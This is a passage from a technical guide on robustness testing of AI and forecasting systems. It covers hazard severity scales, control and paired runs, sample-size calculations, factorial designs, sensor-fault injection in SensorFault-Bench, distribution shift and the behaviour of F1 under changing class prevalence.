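Many hazards vary in severity, which a tester can set in several ways. The simplest is to use a physical quantity, such as the units of noise added to a gas-flow reading. To put different sensors on one scale, the tester can divide this quantity by each signal's normal variation. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) uses a severity scale from 0 to 1. At severity 1, noise has the same standard deviation as the signal, drift reaches 0.75 standard deviations and missing data take up half of the input period.

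With such a scale, a tester can plot error against severity and compare two systems under the same hazard. The scale doesn't show which hazard is worse, because there is no basis for equating the loss of half the data with a drift of 0.75 standard deviations. Windmann and colleagues chose these endpoints to make datasets comparable and did not base them on how often such faults occur. In most of their tests, a higher severity also affects more sensors, so the scale combines a fault's strength with its extent.

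*What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) shows why hazards are difficult to compare. On images that models had previously classified correctly, natural transformations caused errors 2.0% of the time. Artificial corruptions caused errors 6.5% of the time at one severity and 13.7% at a higher one. Because the corruptions were also stronger, the paper does not attribute the differences it found between the two sets to the type of change alone.

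For language-model agents, the severity parameter is often a probability. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) defines light, medium and heavy levels at which 5–10%, 15–20% and 25–30% of tool calls fail. These rates were chosen for a test rather than observed in service. At any given rate, agents that make more calls are more likely to encounter a fault. If each call independently has a 10% chance of failing, the chance of at least one fault is 19% for an agent that makes two calls and 65% for one that makes ten.

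Testers can instead set a hazard's severity by how often a hazard of that strength occurs in the field. Flood engineers do this when they design for a hundred-year flood. A factory could test its AI system at the noise level that its sensors exceed for one hour in every thousand. Testers who know how often each level occurs can estimate how often the system will fail and rank hazards by the damage they are likely to do in a year.

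That requires records of exposure as well as events. Pan and colleagues demonstrate this with reports of disengagements, which occur when a self-driving car being tested in California leaves autonomous mode. Between December 2017 and November 2019, Waymo had 224 disengagements and Zoox had 58. But Waymo drove much further, so its rate was 0.08 per 1,000 miles, compared with 0.59 for Zoox. Descriptions of AI incidents seldom include an equivalent of mileage, and Pan and colleagues use these descriptions only to classify causes.

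The tester can also raise the dose until performance falls below the minimum. If the classifier fails at three units of noise and its sensors normally have one, it has a threefold margin. Margins allow some comparison between hazards because each is relative to normal conditions. To estimate the probability of failure, the tester also needs to know how often the dose occurs. A simple search for the threshold assumes that more of a hazard does more harm, which was not always true of the perturbed grid agent.

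Monitoring systems have thresholds as well. In *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2026), a fault detector became reliable only once sensor noise reached a standard deviation of about 0.010 to 0.011. Both the system's failure threshold and the monitor's detection threshold are worth finding. If a classifier fails at three units of noise but its alarm goes off only at five, any noise between those levels causes silent failures.

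### Controls, pairing and order

Besides baseline runs with no hazard, some experiments need a control for the injection tool, because the tool itself might slow the system or alter its messages. Iannillo and colleagues ran each task without their tool, with the tool connected but idle, and with faults. They found no significant difference between the first two conditions.

In 27 of the 450 runs with faults, the agent gave a plausible answer without using its tools properly. The faults explain few of these cases, because the same thing happened in 21 runs with the idle tool and 16 runs without it. Without these controls, the behaviour could have been mistaken for a way of coping with broken tools.

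Each run with a hazard should have a matching run that differs only in the hazard, with the same inputs and the same random seed (the number that starts a program's random choices). Windmann and colleagues feed a forecasting model clean and corrupted versions of the same sensor history and score both forecasts against the same future values, so any change in error comes from the fault.

Matching is harder with an agent, because its behavior affects which faults it meets. Suppose a program draws a random number before each tool call to decide whether the call fails. If an agent makes one extra call, it uses up a number, and every later call gets a different draw. *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation-Obligation Coupling* (2026) avoids this with keyed randomness, in which each draw depends on a fixed label rather than on the number of earlier calls, so the schedule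 of faults stays the same for every system tested.

Even with a fixed fault schedule, an agent that calls no tools encounters no tool faults. In the experiment by Iannillo and colleagues, 55 of the 450 runs in the fault condition encountered none. Excluding these runs increases the average drop in task score from 60% to 67%. Both figures are worth reporting, since an agent may cope with unreliable tools partly by avoiding them.

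The tester should randomize the order of the runs. If all the clean runs are in the morning and all the hazard runs are in the afternoon, the effect of a warmer workshop could be mistaken for an effect of the hazard. An online language model may also change during a long experiment for reasons the tester can't see. Between runs, the tester has to clear anything that could carry over, such as an agent's memory of an earlier fault.

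### How many tasks are enough

Suppose a tester wants to detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85%. A common choice is to accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when the hazard has no effect, and to require 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size. For two separate groups of tasks, the number needed in each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.05² ≈ 680.

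The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. The middle term measures how much right-or-wrong results vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, smaller effects require many more tasks. Detecting a fall from 90% to 87.5% would require about 2,500 tasks per condition. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides free software for this calculation.

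Pairing can greatly reduce the number of circuits needed. When the same circuits go through the classifier with and without the hazard, the difficulty of each circuit cancels out, and only circuits whose result changes provide evidence. Suppose the hazard turns 6% of all results from right to wrong and 1% from wrong to right. Accuracy still falls by five points, but about 220 circuits are now enough, each processed twice. If the two results for a circuit were unrelated, 13.5% would change from right to wrong and 8.5% from wrong to right. The tester would then need about 690 circuits, so pairing would save nothing.

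Running the same task again is much less useful than adding a new one. An agent that fails a hard task will probably fail it again, so ten attempts at that task provide little information about other tasks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) considers questions whose difficulty is spread evenly. Asking each question twice reduces the variance of the average score by a third, and asking it four times reduces it by half. No number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the remaining variance comes from the choice of questions.

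Repeated runs of the same task can provide much less information than the same number of independent runs. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) reports an experiment with 13 repeats of each of 36 tasks. Those 468 runs provided only as much information as about 38 to 195 independent results, depending on the model and the outcome measured. Iannillo and colleagues had 1,350 runs but only 25 distinct tasks. Under faults, their larger model completed 4.4 percentage points fewer runs than the smaller one, but the 95% confidence interval for this difference was −0.2 to 9.3, so the experiment did not establish which model was better.

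Different tasks can also resemble one another. Miller found that the standard error on a reading test with several questions about each passage was 1.34 points, but wrongly treating the questions as independent gave 0.44 points. Circuits printed one after another share a nozzle and a batch of ink, so 680 from a single morning may contain far less information than 680 from many days. The analysis should treat each task or batch as a unit, for example by resampling whole batches, which Chandrahas's software can do.

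Testing many hazards raises the chance of a false alarm, in which a harmless hazard appears to have an effect. If seven hazards are harmless and each independent test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 30%. Dividing the 5% by seven corrects for this but raises the number of tasks needed per condition from 680 to about 1,080.

### Single hazards and combinations

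Windmann and colleagues inject one fault at a time, which makes the cause of any drop in performance clear, but real hazards can coincide. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) gave agents the same tasks with no hazard, with single hazards and with several together. In the combined runs, 18.9% of failures did not occur in any of the matching single-hazard runs. Some of these failures may be due to chance, since agents vary from run to run, but others may be due to interactions, in which one hazard changes the effect of another. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) checks for a stricter form of interaction, in which a combination does more damage than the worst of its parts alone.

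A full factorial design tests every combination. Seven hazards, each present or absent, have 2⁷ = 128 combinations. Adding severity levels or system settings quickly increases that number. Zeng and colleagues' circuit-printing experiment had 1,458 scenarios.

A fractional factorial design tests a chosen subset of the combinations. With 16 combinations, a tester can separate the main effect of each of the seven hazards (its average effect across the other conditions) from every two-way interaction. But the 21 two-way interactions fall into seven groups of three, and the design can't distinguish those within a group. The tester might find a strong interaction without knowing whether it is between a stuck sensor and a dead node or between noise and delayed messages. Jones and Montgomery (2010), in *Alternatives to resolution IV screening designs in 16 runs*, note that experimenters often have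 to add runs to resolve this ambiguity. They also warn that the main effects are clear only if interactions among three or more hazards are negligible.

With 32 combinations of seven hazards, a tester can estimate all seven main effects and 15 of the 21 two-way interactions, according to SAS's *Example 7.11 Resolution 4 Design with Minimum Aberration*. An eight-combination design in MathWorks' *Fractional Factorial Designs* can't separate main effects from two-way interactions, so a hazard that has no effect by itself could appear harmful.

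Each combination still needs many tasks, but factorial designs use them efficiently. In the 16-combination design, each hazard is present in eight combinations and absent from the other eight. Running 85 tasks in each combination, 1,360 in total, therefore gives 680 tasks with any given hazard and 680 without it. Testing the seven hazards separately against a shared control, with 680 tasks in each of the eight groups, would take 5,440.

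The standard version of this smaller design never tests a hazard alone, which is a drawback for AI systems. Its 16 combinations are one with no hazards, seven with three, seven with four and one with all seven. If three hazards already reduce the classifier to guessing, a fourth can do little further damage and will look harmless. Adding the seven single-hazard combinations brings the total to 23 and shows whether the other hazards hid a hazard's effect.

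Testers can also use judgment to choose which faults to combine. *POIROT* (2026) tests a team of AI agents with five single faults, nine of the ten possible pairs and one scenario with all five faults. These tests show the effects of each fault alone and of most pairs, but not of groups of three or four.

Some hazards don't fit a present-or-absent design. For example, the proportions of different classes in a dataset must add up to 100%, so raising one lowers another. *Investigating the Robustness of Artificial Intelligent Algorithms with Mixture Experiments* (2020) therefore varies them with a mixture design, a method chemists use for recipes. With three classes, seven mixtures cover the range from 98% of one class to equal shares of all three. Testing each mixture with two algorithms and two datasets makes 28 combinations.

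## Injecting sensor faults and noise

A tester can imitate many kinds of sensor fault by overwriting recorded readings. *Tureis* (2026), a paper on smart-home sensors, distinguishes fail-stop faults, which shut a sensor down, from non-fail-stop faults, which leave it running but sending wrong data. The stuck gas-flow sensor described earlier has a non-fail-stop fault.

### Writing a fault into a signal

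Testers usually standardize each signal first, so one fault definition works for every sensor. They subtract the signal's average in the training data and divide by its standard deviation, a measure of how much it normally varies. For a temperature that averages 50°C with a standard deviation of 2°C, a reading of 54°C becomes 2.

Windmann and colleagues define eight faults this way for their benchmark, SensorFault-Bench. In the table, x is a standardized reading, and the window is the 96 hours of readings that a model receives.

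| Fault | Change to the signal | At severity 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drift | x + b throughout the window | b = 0.75 |
| Attenuation | a × x throughout the window | a = 0.25 |
| Noise | x + σz, with a new random z at each step | σ = 1 |
| Spike | x + h at one random step | h = 7.5 |
| Time stretching | Half the window replays too slowly | One-fifth of normal speed |
| Time compression | Half the window replays too fast | Ten times normal speed |
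| Stuck sensor | The last good reading repeats | 95 of the 96 hours |
| Missing data | The last good reading repeats in every channel | 48 of the 96 hours |

Fault names vary between papers. Windmann and colleagues use "drift" to mean a constant offset. *Self-Calibration Methods for Uncontrolled Environments in Sensor Networks* (2019) defines it as a change over time in a sensor's offset or its gain, the factor by which it multiplies the true value. *Numerical benchmark for damage identification in Structural Health Monitoring* (2026) simulates gradual drift and constant bias as separate faults. The difference hardly matters over a short window, because drift that has built up over months looks constant within it. For example, the 2019 survey cites a data sheet for electrochemical sensors whose gain drifts by at most 5% a year, or about 0.05% in 96 hours. Testing when an alarm would detect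 drift requires simulating it gradually over months of data.

Standardizing also changes the effect of attenuation. A sensor that lost three-quarters of its gain would report 13.5°C at a true temperature of 54°C, and a simple range check would catch it. Injecting the same fault into standardized data multiplies the reading of 2 by 0.25, giving 0.5, which corresponds to 51°C. The injected fault shrinks the signal's swings around its average and leaves every reading plausible.

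A spike of 7.5 standard deviations is much easier to catch. Windmann and colleagues inject it after preprocessing, reasoning that live systems often have no outlier filter. If the system under test has one, the tester should add the spike before the filter.

Timing faults imitate clocks that run at the wrong speed. If the true readings are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, replaying them at half speed gives 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. Replaying them too fast can use up the recording, and the final value then repeats. At severity 1, repeats fill 86% of the compressed stretch on average, so the test mostly covers frozen readings.

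A stuck sensor can freeze at an ordinary value or an extreme one. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2026) fixes the signal at up to three standard deviations above its average, while Windmann and colleagues repeat the last good reading, which an alarm is less likely to catch. Windmann and colleagues also fill missing data with the last good reading, as many live systems do, so nothing in the model's input shows that data is missing. Some models accept an explicit marker for gaps and might perform better, but their benchmark doesn't test them. Such a marker would help with a stuck sensor only if a separate detector had flagged the fault.

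### Signal-to-noise ratio

Engineers often state the strength of noise relative to the signal, as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (dB):

SNR = 20 × log₁₀(standard deviation of the signal / standard deviation of the noise)

If a temperature signal has a standard deviation of 2°C, noise of 0.2°C gives a ratio of 10, or 20 dB. Noise of 1°C gives a ratio of 2, or about 6 dB. At 0 dB, the noise varies as much as the signal.

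The strongest noise in SensorFault-Bench has a standard deviation of 1, the same as a standardized signal, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 0 dB. Brandt and colleagues go up to a noise level of 3, or about −9.5 dB. Both groups call their strongest setting severity 1, so it is safer to compare the two in decibels.

Noise can be harmful even when the signal-to-noise ratio is high. Outdoor temperature might have a standard deviation of 10°C over a year but typically change by only 1°C in an hour. Noise of 1°C then gives a ratio of 20 dB, although it is as large as the changes an hourly forecast has to predict. Testers should therefore state the period over which they calculated the signal's standard deviation.

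Testing at several noise levels is also important, because the ranking of two models can reverse. *EIDOS* (2026) introduces a forecasting model of the same name and compares it with Chronos-2, which was pretrained on many kinds of data so that it can forecast new signals without further training. Chronos-2 had the lower error on clean inputs, but its error rose faster with noise. At the highest noise level, about 2 dB, EIDOS had the lower error.

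### How SensorFault-Bench works

Windmann and colleagues published SensorFault-Bench in May 2026. It uses four datasets to test models that forecast values from the last 96 hours of readings. In two of the datasets, the models forecast a single quantity six hours ahead. One has them forecast fine-particle pollution at a Beijing monitoring station from 12 input channels, and the second has them forecast a wind turbine's power output from 65. In the other two, ETTh1 and Traffic, they forecast every channel for the next 96 hours. ETTh1 has seven measurements from an electricity transformer, and Traffic has lane occupancy from 862 freeway sensors around San Francisco.

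The researchers compared seven forecasters. The simplest, the seasonal naive forecast, repeats past values. They used Chronos-2 without further training and trained the other five on each dataset: DLinear (a linear model), GRU (a recurrent network, which processes the history one step at a time), ModernTCN (a convolutional network), TSMixer (a network of fully connected layers) and PatchTST (a transformer, the type of network used in language models).

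They evaluated each forecaster on 10,000 test windows. For each window and fault, they drew a severity uniformly at random between 0 and 1. Missing data always affects every channel. For all other faults, the number of affected channels rises with severity, from one to half of the eligible channels. On ETTh1, for example, a severity of 0.5 affects two of the seven channels and a severity of 1 affects four.

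The researchers leave the targets unchanged, so they score every forecast against what really happened. If they had frozen the target along with the input, a model that repeated the frozen reading would have scored perfectly.

For each fault, the degradation ratio introduced earlier becomes

D = MSE under the fault / MSE on clean data,

where MSE is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between forecast and truth. The main robustness score is the largest D among the eight faults, because an average could hide one severe weakness.

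### Clean error, degradation and error under fault

Windmann and colleagues report three numbers for each model: its clean error, its largest D and its error under the fault that produced that D. These are the results for Traffic:

| Forecaster | Clean MSE | Largest D | MSE under worst fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seasonal naive | 1.270 | 1.210 | 1.537 |
| DLinear | 0.684 | 1.177 | 0.806 |
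| GRU | 0.726 | 1.284 | 0.932 |
| ModernTCN | 0.575 | 1.265 | 0.728 |
| TSMixer | 0.631 | 1.290 | 0.814 |
| PatchTST | 0.453 | 1.676 | 0.759 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.602 | 1.911 | 1.150 |

PatchTST has a lower error under its worst fault (0.759) than the seasonal naive forecast has with every sensor working (1.270). The seasonal naive forecast still looks much better on D alone, because its high clean error makes the ratio low.

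D tends to penalize accurate models. A fault that adds 0.1 to the error gives a D of 1.5 if the clean error was 0.2, but only 1.2 if it was 0.5. A model that ignored its sensors and always forecast the same value would get a perfect D of 1. GRU has the lowest D on ETTh1, 1.064, but its clean error of 0.664 is worse than the seasonal naive forecast's 0.634.

Error under fault is the most useful of the three numbers for someone choosing a model, but it doesn't show why a model did well. The model may withstand faults, or it may have started from a low clean error, and an engineer trying to improve it needs to know which. The worst fault can also differ between models, so an operator mainly concerned about stuck sensors should compare the errors for that fault.

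Brandt and colleagues add a baseline that always predicts the average. They studied virtual sensors, which estimate something hard to measure from available sensors, such as heart rate from a wristband. For each model, they found the lowest fault severity at which it did no better than the baseline. Although they injected faults into only one channel at a time, all six types of model fell to the baseline's level under at least one fault.

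### Which models held up

In SensorFault-Bench, the model with the lowest clean error also had the lowest error under fault on only one of the four datasets:

| Dataset | Lowest clean MSE | Lowest degradation (D) | Lowest MSE under worst fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beijing air | GRU (0.281) | TSMixer (1.153) | GRU (0.352) |
| Wind turbine | ModernTCN (0.336) | GRU (1.064) | GRU (0.368) |
| ETTh1 | PatchTST (0.431) | GRU (1.064) | DLinear (0.548) |
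| Traffic | PatchTST (0.453) | DLinear (1.177) | ModernTCN (0.728) |

When Windmann and colleagues repeated the training with two more random seeds, the same models led each column, but individual scores were less stable. PatchTST's clean error on the Beijing data stayed between 0.330 and 0.338 in the three runs, while its largest D was 1.376, 3.460 and 1.347. In the second run, 14 versions of PatchTST had a validation error within 3% of the best, and their values of D ranged from 1.284 to 3.460. The usual procedure of picking the version with the lowest validation error had selected the most fragile one. A published robustness score for an architecture therefore cannot replace testing the particular model that will go into service.

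Chronos-2 had the largest degradation on ETTh1 (1.448) and Traffic (1.911), both from stuck sensors. It degraded less than most models on the other datasets, but its clean error on the Beijing data was about the same as that from repeating the last reading, and on the wind turbine data it was slightly higher. Windmann and colleagues suggest that a model with no training on the task may struggle to tell a frozen sensor from a process that has become steady, but they did not test this.

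*TS-Fault* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 forecasters and found a similar weakness. Pretrained models were the most accurate on clean data and the most fragile under faults. Their fragility can't be due only to how the ratio is calculated, because the model with the second-lowest clean error performed worst under faults.

### Why the worst fault depends on the task

On the Beijing and wind turbine data, noise was the worst fault for four of the seven models, and drift or attenuation for most of the rest. On ETTh1 and Traffic, the worst fault for every model was a stuck sensor or missing data. The datasets differ in many ways, including how far ahead and how many channels the models forecast, so this comparison alone cannot explain why the worst faults differed.

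Windmann and colleagues separated two of these differences in an ablation, an experiment that changes one part of a setup at a time. They kept the ETTh1 inputs and faults the same but varied the target (all seven channels or only oil temperature) and the forecast length (96 hours or 6). With 96-hour forecasts, switching the target from all channels to oil temperature changed the worst fault for all seven models from a stuck sensor or missing data to noise or attenuation. With 6-hour forecasts, it did so for every model except DLinear, for which attenuation was the worst fault with either target. Changing the forecast length moved only DLinear from one group of faults to the other.

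One possible reason is that oil temperature is easy to forecast six hours ahead, with a clean error of only 0.021 for the seasonal naive forecast. This forecast repeats a past reading, including any noise in it. The injected noise should add about 0.13 to the squared error, averaged over all severities and over the chance that the oil sensor is among the affected channels. The measured error rose from 0.021 to 0.160, a D of about 7.5.

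With all seven channels as targets, noise should again add about 0.13 to the error on average. But the clean error is now 0.465, so D would be only about 1.3. Missing data gave a D of 1.64, which made it the worst fault. The noise was no weaker than before, but it was small compared with the clean error of this harder forecast. A factory therefore can't assume that a fault ranking from one model will hold for another model that predicts something else from the same sensors.

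### Hardening methods

Windmann and colleagues also tested seven methods of making models more robust, comparing each hardened model with an ordinary version of the same architecture. No method reduced degradation on every dataset in all three training runs. The table gives each run's average change in the largest D for three of the methods. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Method | Beijing air | Wind turbine | ETTh1 | Traffic |
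| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial training | −0.136, −0.341, −0.170 | −0.059, −0.033, −0.103 | 0.000, 0.002, −0.001 | 0.023, 0.023, 0.009 |
| Fault augmentation | −0.039, −0.218, 0.009 | −0.019, 0.043, −0.052 | −0.001, −0.003, −0.003 | −0.025, −0.009, −0.043 |
| RevIN | 0.053, 0.099, 0.043 | 0.110, 0.144, 0.041 | 0.124, 0.131, 0.121 | 0.267, 0.291, 0.274 |

Adversarial training trains a model on small input changes chosen to increase its error as much as possible. It helped on the datasets where noise and other wrong values did the most damage, but not on Traffic, where the main problem was lost information. Fault augmentation trains the model on simulated faults. To avoid training any model on the test faults, the researchers used a separate set that included gradual drift and lost data packets. Fault augmentation helped consistently on Traffic.

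RevIN rescales each channel using its average and spread in the current window, then reverses the rescaling on the forecast. It reduced error on clean data for ETTh1 and Traffic but increased degradation everywhere. The increase may come from how RevIN handles persistent faults. If a sensor reads 0.75 too high throughout the window, RevIN subtracts the offset from the input and then adds it back to the forecast.

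Brandt and colleagues tested three hardening methods on a transformer, and all three raised its error on clean data. The hardened transformer roughly matched the most robust models in the study, including ordinary ensembles of decision trees with no special training.

### The 2025 benchmark

In *Quantifying Robustness*, Windmann, Boschmann and colleagues (2025) compared nine types of model on six datasets. They injected ten disturbances, each into 10% of the sensors. For each disturbance, they divided clean error by disturbed error and averaged the result over severities, so a score of 1 meant no increase in error. They then multiplied the ten scores together. A single number like this is hard to interpret because ten scores of 0.9 give about the same result, 0.35, as nine scores of 1 and one of 0.35.

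DLinear had the lowest forecasting error in that study, 0.259, but also the lowest robustness score, 0.275. LSTM, a recurrent network, had the highest robustness score, 0.641, with nearly twice DLinear's error. The later benchmark only partly supports this pattern, because DLinear degraded most on the Beijing data but least on Traffic. This suggests that DLinear's low robustness score in the earlier study depended on the choice of datasets and faults.

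In the 2025 missing-data test, removing more data sometimes improved performance. The researchers attributed this to repeating cycles in the data. Their procedure probably also contributed. The model forecast from the last available reading, so removing data changed the period it had to forecast, and a longer gap could move that period to an easier part of the cycle. SensorFault-Bench avoids this problem by keeping its targets fixed.

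### Physical severity and overlapping faults

Windmann and colleagues warn that faults with the same severity on their scale can differ in physical size. An offset of 0.75 standard deviations is 1.5°C for a signal with a standard deviation of 2°C, but 7.5°C for one with a standard deviation of 10°C. The smaller offset might come from an aging sensor, while the larger one would suggest a broken sensor. The benchmark's software lets a tester adjust the scale's maximum for a particular system.

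The mix of mild and severe faults can also change which model looks best. When the researchers drew mild faults more often, reducing the average severity from one-half to one-third, the model with the lowest degradation stayed the same on all four datasets. But on Traffic, PatchTST now had a lower error under fault than ModernTCN, 0.624 against 0.666. If real faults resembled the injected ones, an operator would do better with PatchTST when sensor faults were usually mild and with ModernTCN when they were more severe.

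SensorFault-Bench injects one fault at a time, and only missing data can affect more than about half of the channels, although Windmann and colleagues cite a buoy on which a low battery disturbed every temperature sensor. The benchmark also leaves out faults that change the process being measured, because a recording cannot show how the process would have responded.

These omissions could matter a great deal, because a model with a low D in SensorFault-Bench may still fail badly under conditions like those Zhao and colleagues simulate. Some of their faults affect more than the readings, as when drift in one sensor changes the true state of equipment downstream. The forecasters largely kept their clean-data ranking when faults altered only the observations, but the ranking changed when faults altered the underlying process, and every catastrophic failure in the study occurred under faults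 of this second kind. Zhao and colleagues also place each fault in a part of the history that strongly affects the forecast, which makes their test harsher than one with randomly placed faults.

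## Injecting distribution shift and class imbalance

In a distribution shift, the data no longer resemble those the model learned from. Every reading can still be correct, whereas a stuck or noisy sensor gives wrong ones. To inject a shift, a tester changes which circuits the classifier receives or which answers count as correct for them.

### Three kinds of shift

The kinds of shift differ in what happens to the classifier's inputs (the sensor signals) and labels (conforming or nonconforming).

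| Shift | What changes | What stays fixed | Factory example | How to inject it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covariate shift | How often each input occurs | The chance of each label, given the input | A new product needs a higher gas flow | Mix in data from other settings |
| Label shift | The proportions of the classes | The inputs typical of each class | A better process makes defects rarer | Resample the classes |
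| Concept shift | The chance of each label, given the input | How often each input occurs | A customer tightens the limit on resistance | Change the labelling rule |

Zeng and colleagues expect covariate shift wherever a factory adjusts its settings for different products, and they imitated it by mixing normally distributed random data into the inputs. A tester who does this also has to label the added data with the original rule. If each new set of signals keeps the label of the circuit it replaced, the relation between signals and labels changes too, and the test injects two shifts at once.

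Better manufacturing can cause label shift. *Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence Architecture for Industry 5.0 Applications* (2022) describes the inspection of logos printed on Philips shavers and notes that defective samples become scarcer as quality improves. A tester can imitate this by removing defective samples from a batch or adding good ones.

Concept shift is the hardest to notice because the sensor data look the same as before. If a customer tightens the resistance limit, a monitor that watches only the inputs cannot detect the change. Zeng and colleagues simulated five printers and gave each its own labelling rule by altering the last layer of a trained network. They trained separate classifiers for each printer, so the differing rules did no harm. Sending one printer's circuits to another printer's classifier would be a convenient way to inject concept shift, because that classifier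 learned a different rule.

*Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes how some image benchmarks instead divide shifts into diversity shift, where the test data come from a region of inputs missing from training, and correlation shift, where a misleading pattern in the training data changes or reverses. Suppose most of the defective circuits in the training data came from one printer that vibrated more than the others. The classifier may learn to treat vibration as a sign of a defect, and will then make mistakes once a technician fixes the printer's mount. To inject a correlation shift, a tester can select test circuits so that strong vibration goes with good circuits.

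### Kullback–Leibler divergence as a severity scale

Zeng and colleagues set the severity of their input shift by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If p(x) is the probability density of a reading x after the shift and q(x) is its density before, then

KL = the average of ln(p(x)/q(x)) over readings after the shift.

For two normal distributions with the same variance σ² and means m₁ (after) and m₀ (before), the logarithm equals [(x − m₀)² − (x − m₁)²]/(2σ²). Over readings after the shift, (x − m₀)² averages σ² + (m₁ − m₀)², and (x − m₁)² averages σ². Subtracting one from the other leaves

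KL = (m₁ − m₀)²/(2σ²).

A shift of one standard deviation therefore scores 0.5, and a shift of two scores 2. The logarithm measures how strongly one reading indicates a shift. At 0.5 per reading, six independent readings give an average total of 3, which corresponds to odds of about 20 to 1 that the shift has happened. KL divergence thus indicates how quickly someone watching the data could detect a shift.

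A shift's score doesn't indicate how much harm the shift does. Suppose a circuit is defective whenever its gas flow is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the usual average, but the classifier has learned a limit of 1.6. It mislabels the circuits that fall between the two limits. The table shows the classifier's error rate under three shifts that all score 0.5.

| Condition | KL divergence | Circuits mislabelled |
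| --- | --- | --- |
| No shift | 0 | 1.2% |
| Gas flow rises by one standard deviation | 0.5 | 3.4% |
| Gas flow falls by one standard deviation | 0.5 | 0.2% |
| An input the classifier ignores moves by one standard deviation | 0.5 | 1.2% |

The upward shift nearly triples the errors because it moves more circuits into the narrow range where the classifier is wrong, while the downward shift moves circuits out of that range. The last shift has no effect.

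In the circuit-printing experiment, the network may have ignored four of the ten inputs, which were synthetic signals with negligible predictive power. A large shift in those four could produce a high KL divergence but have little effect on performance. Because a network can still learn chance patterns from useless inputs, it is safer to shift each input separately and measure the effect than to assume there is none.

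Different kinds of change can also have the same KL divergence. Moving a randomly chosen tenth of the readings by four standard deviations gives a divergence of about 0.5, the same as moving all of them by one. The divergence also depends on the direction of the comparison. If a signal keeps its mean but doubles its standard deviation, the divergence is 0.81 when averaged over the new readings and 0.32 when averaged over the old ones. A useful description of the hazard therefore includes which inputs moved, in what direction and by how much, and the proportion of data affected. Wang and colleagues, who reanalysed the experiment, list its KL levels only as 0, medium and high, which is too vague for another laboratory to reproduce.

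### How F1 falls when the classifier hasn't changed

Label shift can change a classifier's score even when the classifier works as well as before. This is most likely to happen with F1, a common measure for tasks in which one class matters more than the other.

Here the class of interest is defective circuits, and prevalence (π) is their share of all circuits. The true positive rate (TPR), also called recall, is the share of defective circuits that the classifier flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of good circuits that it flags by mistake. Precision is the share of flagged circuits that really are defective:

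precision = TPR × π / [TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π)]

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Substituting the formula for precision gives

F1 = 2 × TPR × π / [TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π) + π].

Consider a classifier with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.10. These are its results on 1,000 circuits at the three prevalences that Zeng and colleagues used:

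| Prevalence | Defects flagged | Defects missed | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 360 | 40 | 60 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| 25% | 225 | 25 | 75 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 10% | 90 | 10 | 90 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

The classifier flags 90% of defects and 10% of good circuits throughout. F1 falls because there are fewer defects and more good circuits to flag wrongly. Someone who saw only the F1 scores could easily mistake the drop for serious damage to the classifier. If prevalence stayed at 40% and the FPR did not change, the classifier would have to miss 45% of defects for F1 to fall to 0.64.

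The result also depends on which class the tester calls positive. If good circuits are the positive class, the same classifier's F1 rises from 0.92 to 0.94 as defects become rarer. Macro F1, the average of the two classes' F1 scores, falls less than the F1 for defects but still drops from 0.90 to 0.79.

### Calibrated F1 and balanced accuracy

Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, propose calculating F1 as if every test had the same reference prevalence, π₀. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write the formula in terms of counts:

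calibrated F1 = 2TP / (2TP + c × FP + FN), where c = π(1 − π₀) / [π₀(1 − π)].

TP is the number of defects flagged, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of defects missed. With a reference prevalence of 25%, c is 2 for the batch with 40% defects, 1 for the batch with 25% and 1/3 for the batch with 10%. Multiplying the 60, 75 and 90 false alarms by c gives 120, 75 and 30, so calibrated F1 is 0.82 in all three batches.

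Balanced accuracy is simpler. It is the average of the TPR and the share of good circuits that the classifier passes, here (0.90 + 0.90)/2 = 0.90 at any prevalence. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) calls it macro recall and shows that it equals the accuracy a classifier would have if every class were equally common. Random guessing between two classes scores 0.5. The paper also shows that macro F1 changes with prevalence, although researchers often choose it because their classes are imbalanced.

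The choice of measure can determine which classifier ranks higher, and rankings by F1 can reverse as prevalence changes. Suppose a more cautious classifier has a TPR of 0.70 and an FPR of 0.02. At 40% prevalence, its F1 is 0.81, compared with 0.88 for the original classifier. At 10%, its F1 is 0.74, compared with 0.64 for the original. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (Brabec, Komárek and colleagues, 2020) warns that researchers could exploit such reversals by picking a prevalence that favours their own method, and recommends plotting F1 against prevalence instead of reporting one value. Calibrated F1 has the same weakness, because its ranking depends on π₀. Siblini and colleagues advise basing π₀ on realistic values, such as the average prevalence in past data, when monitoring a system in service.

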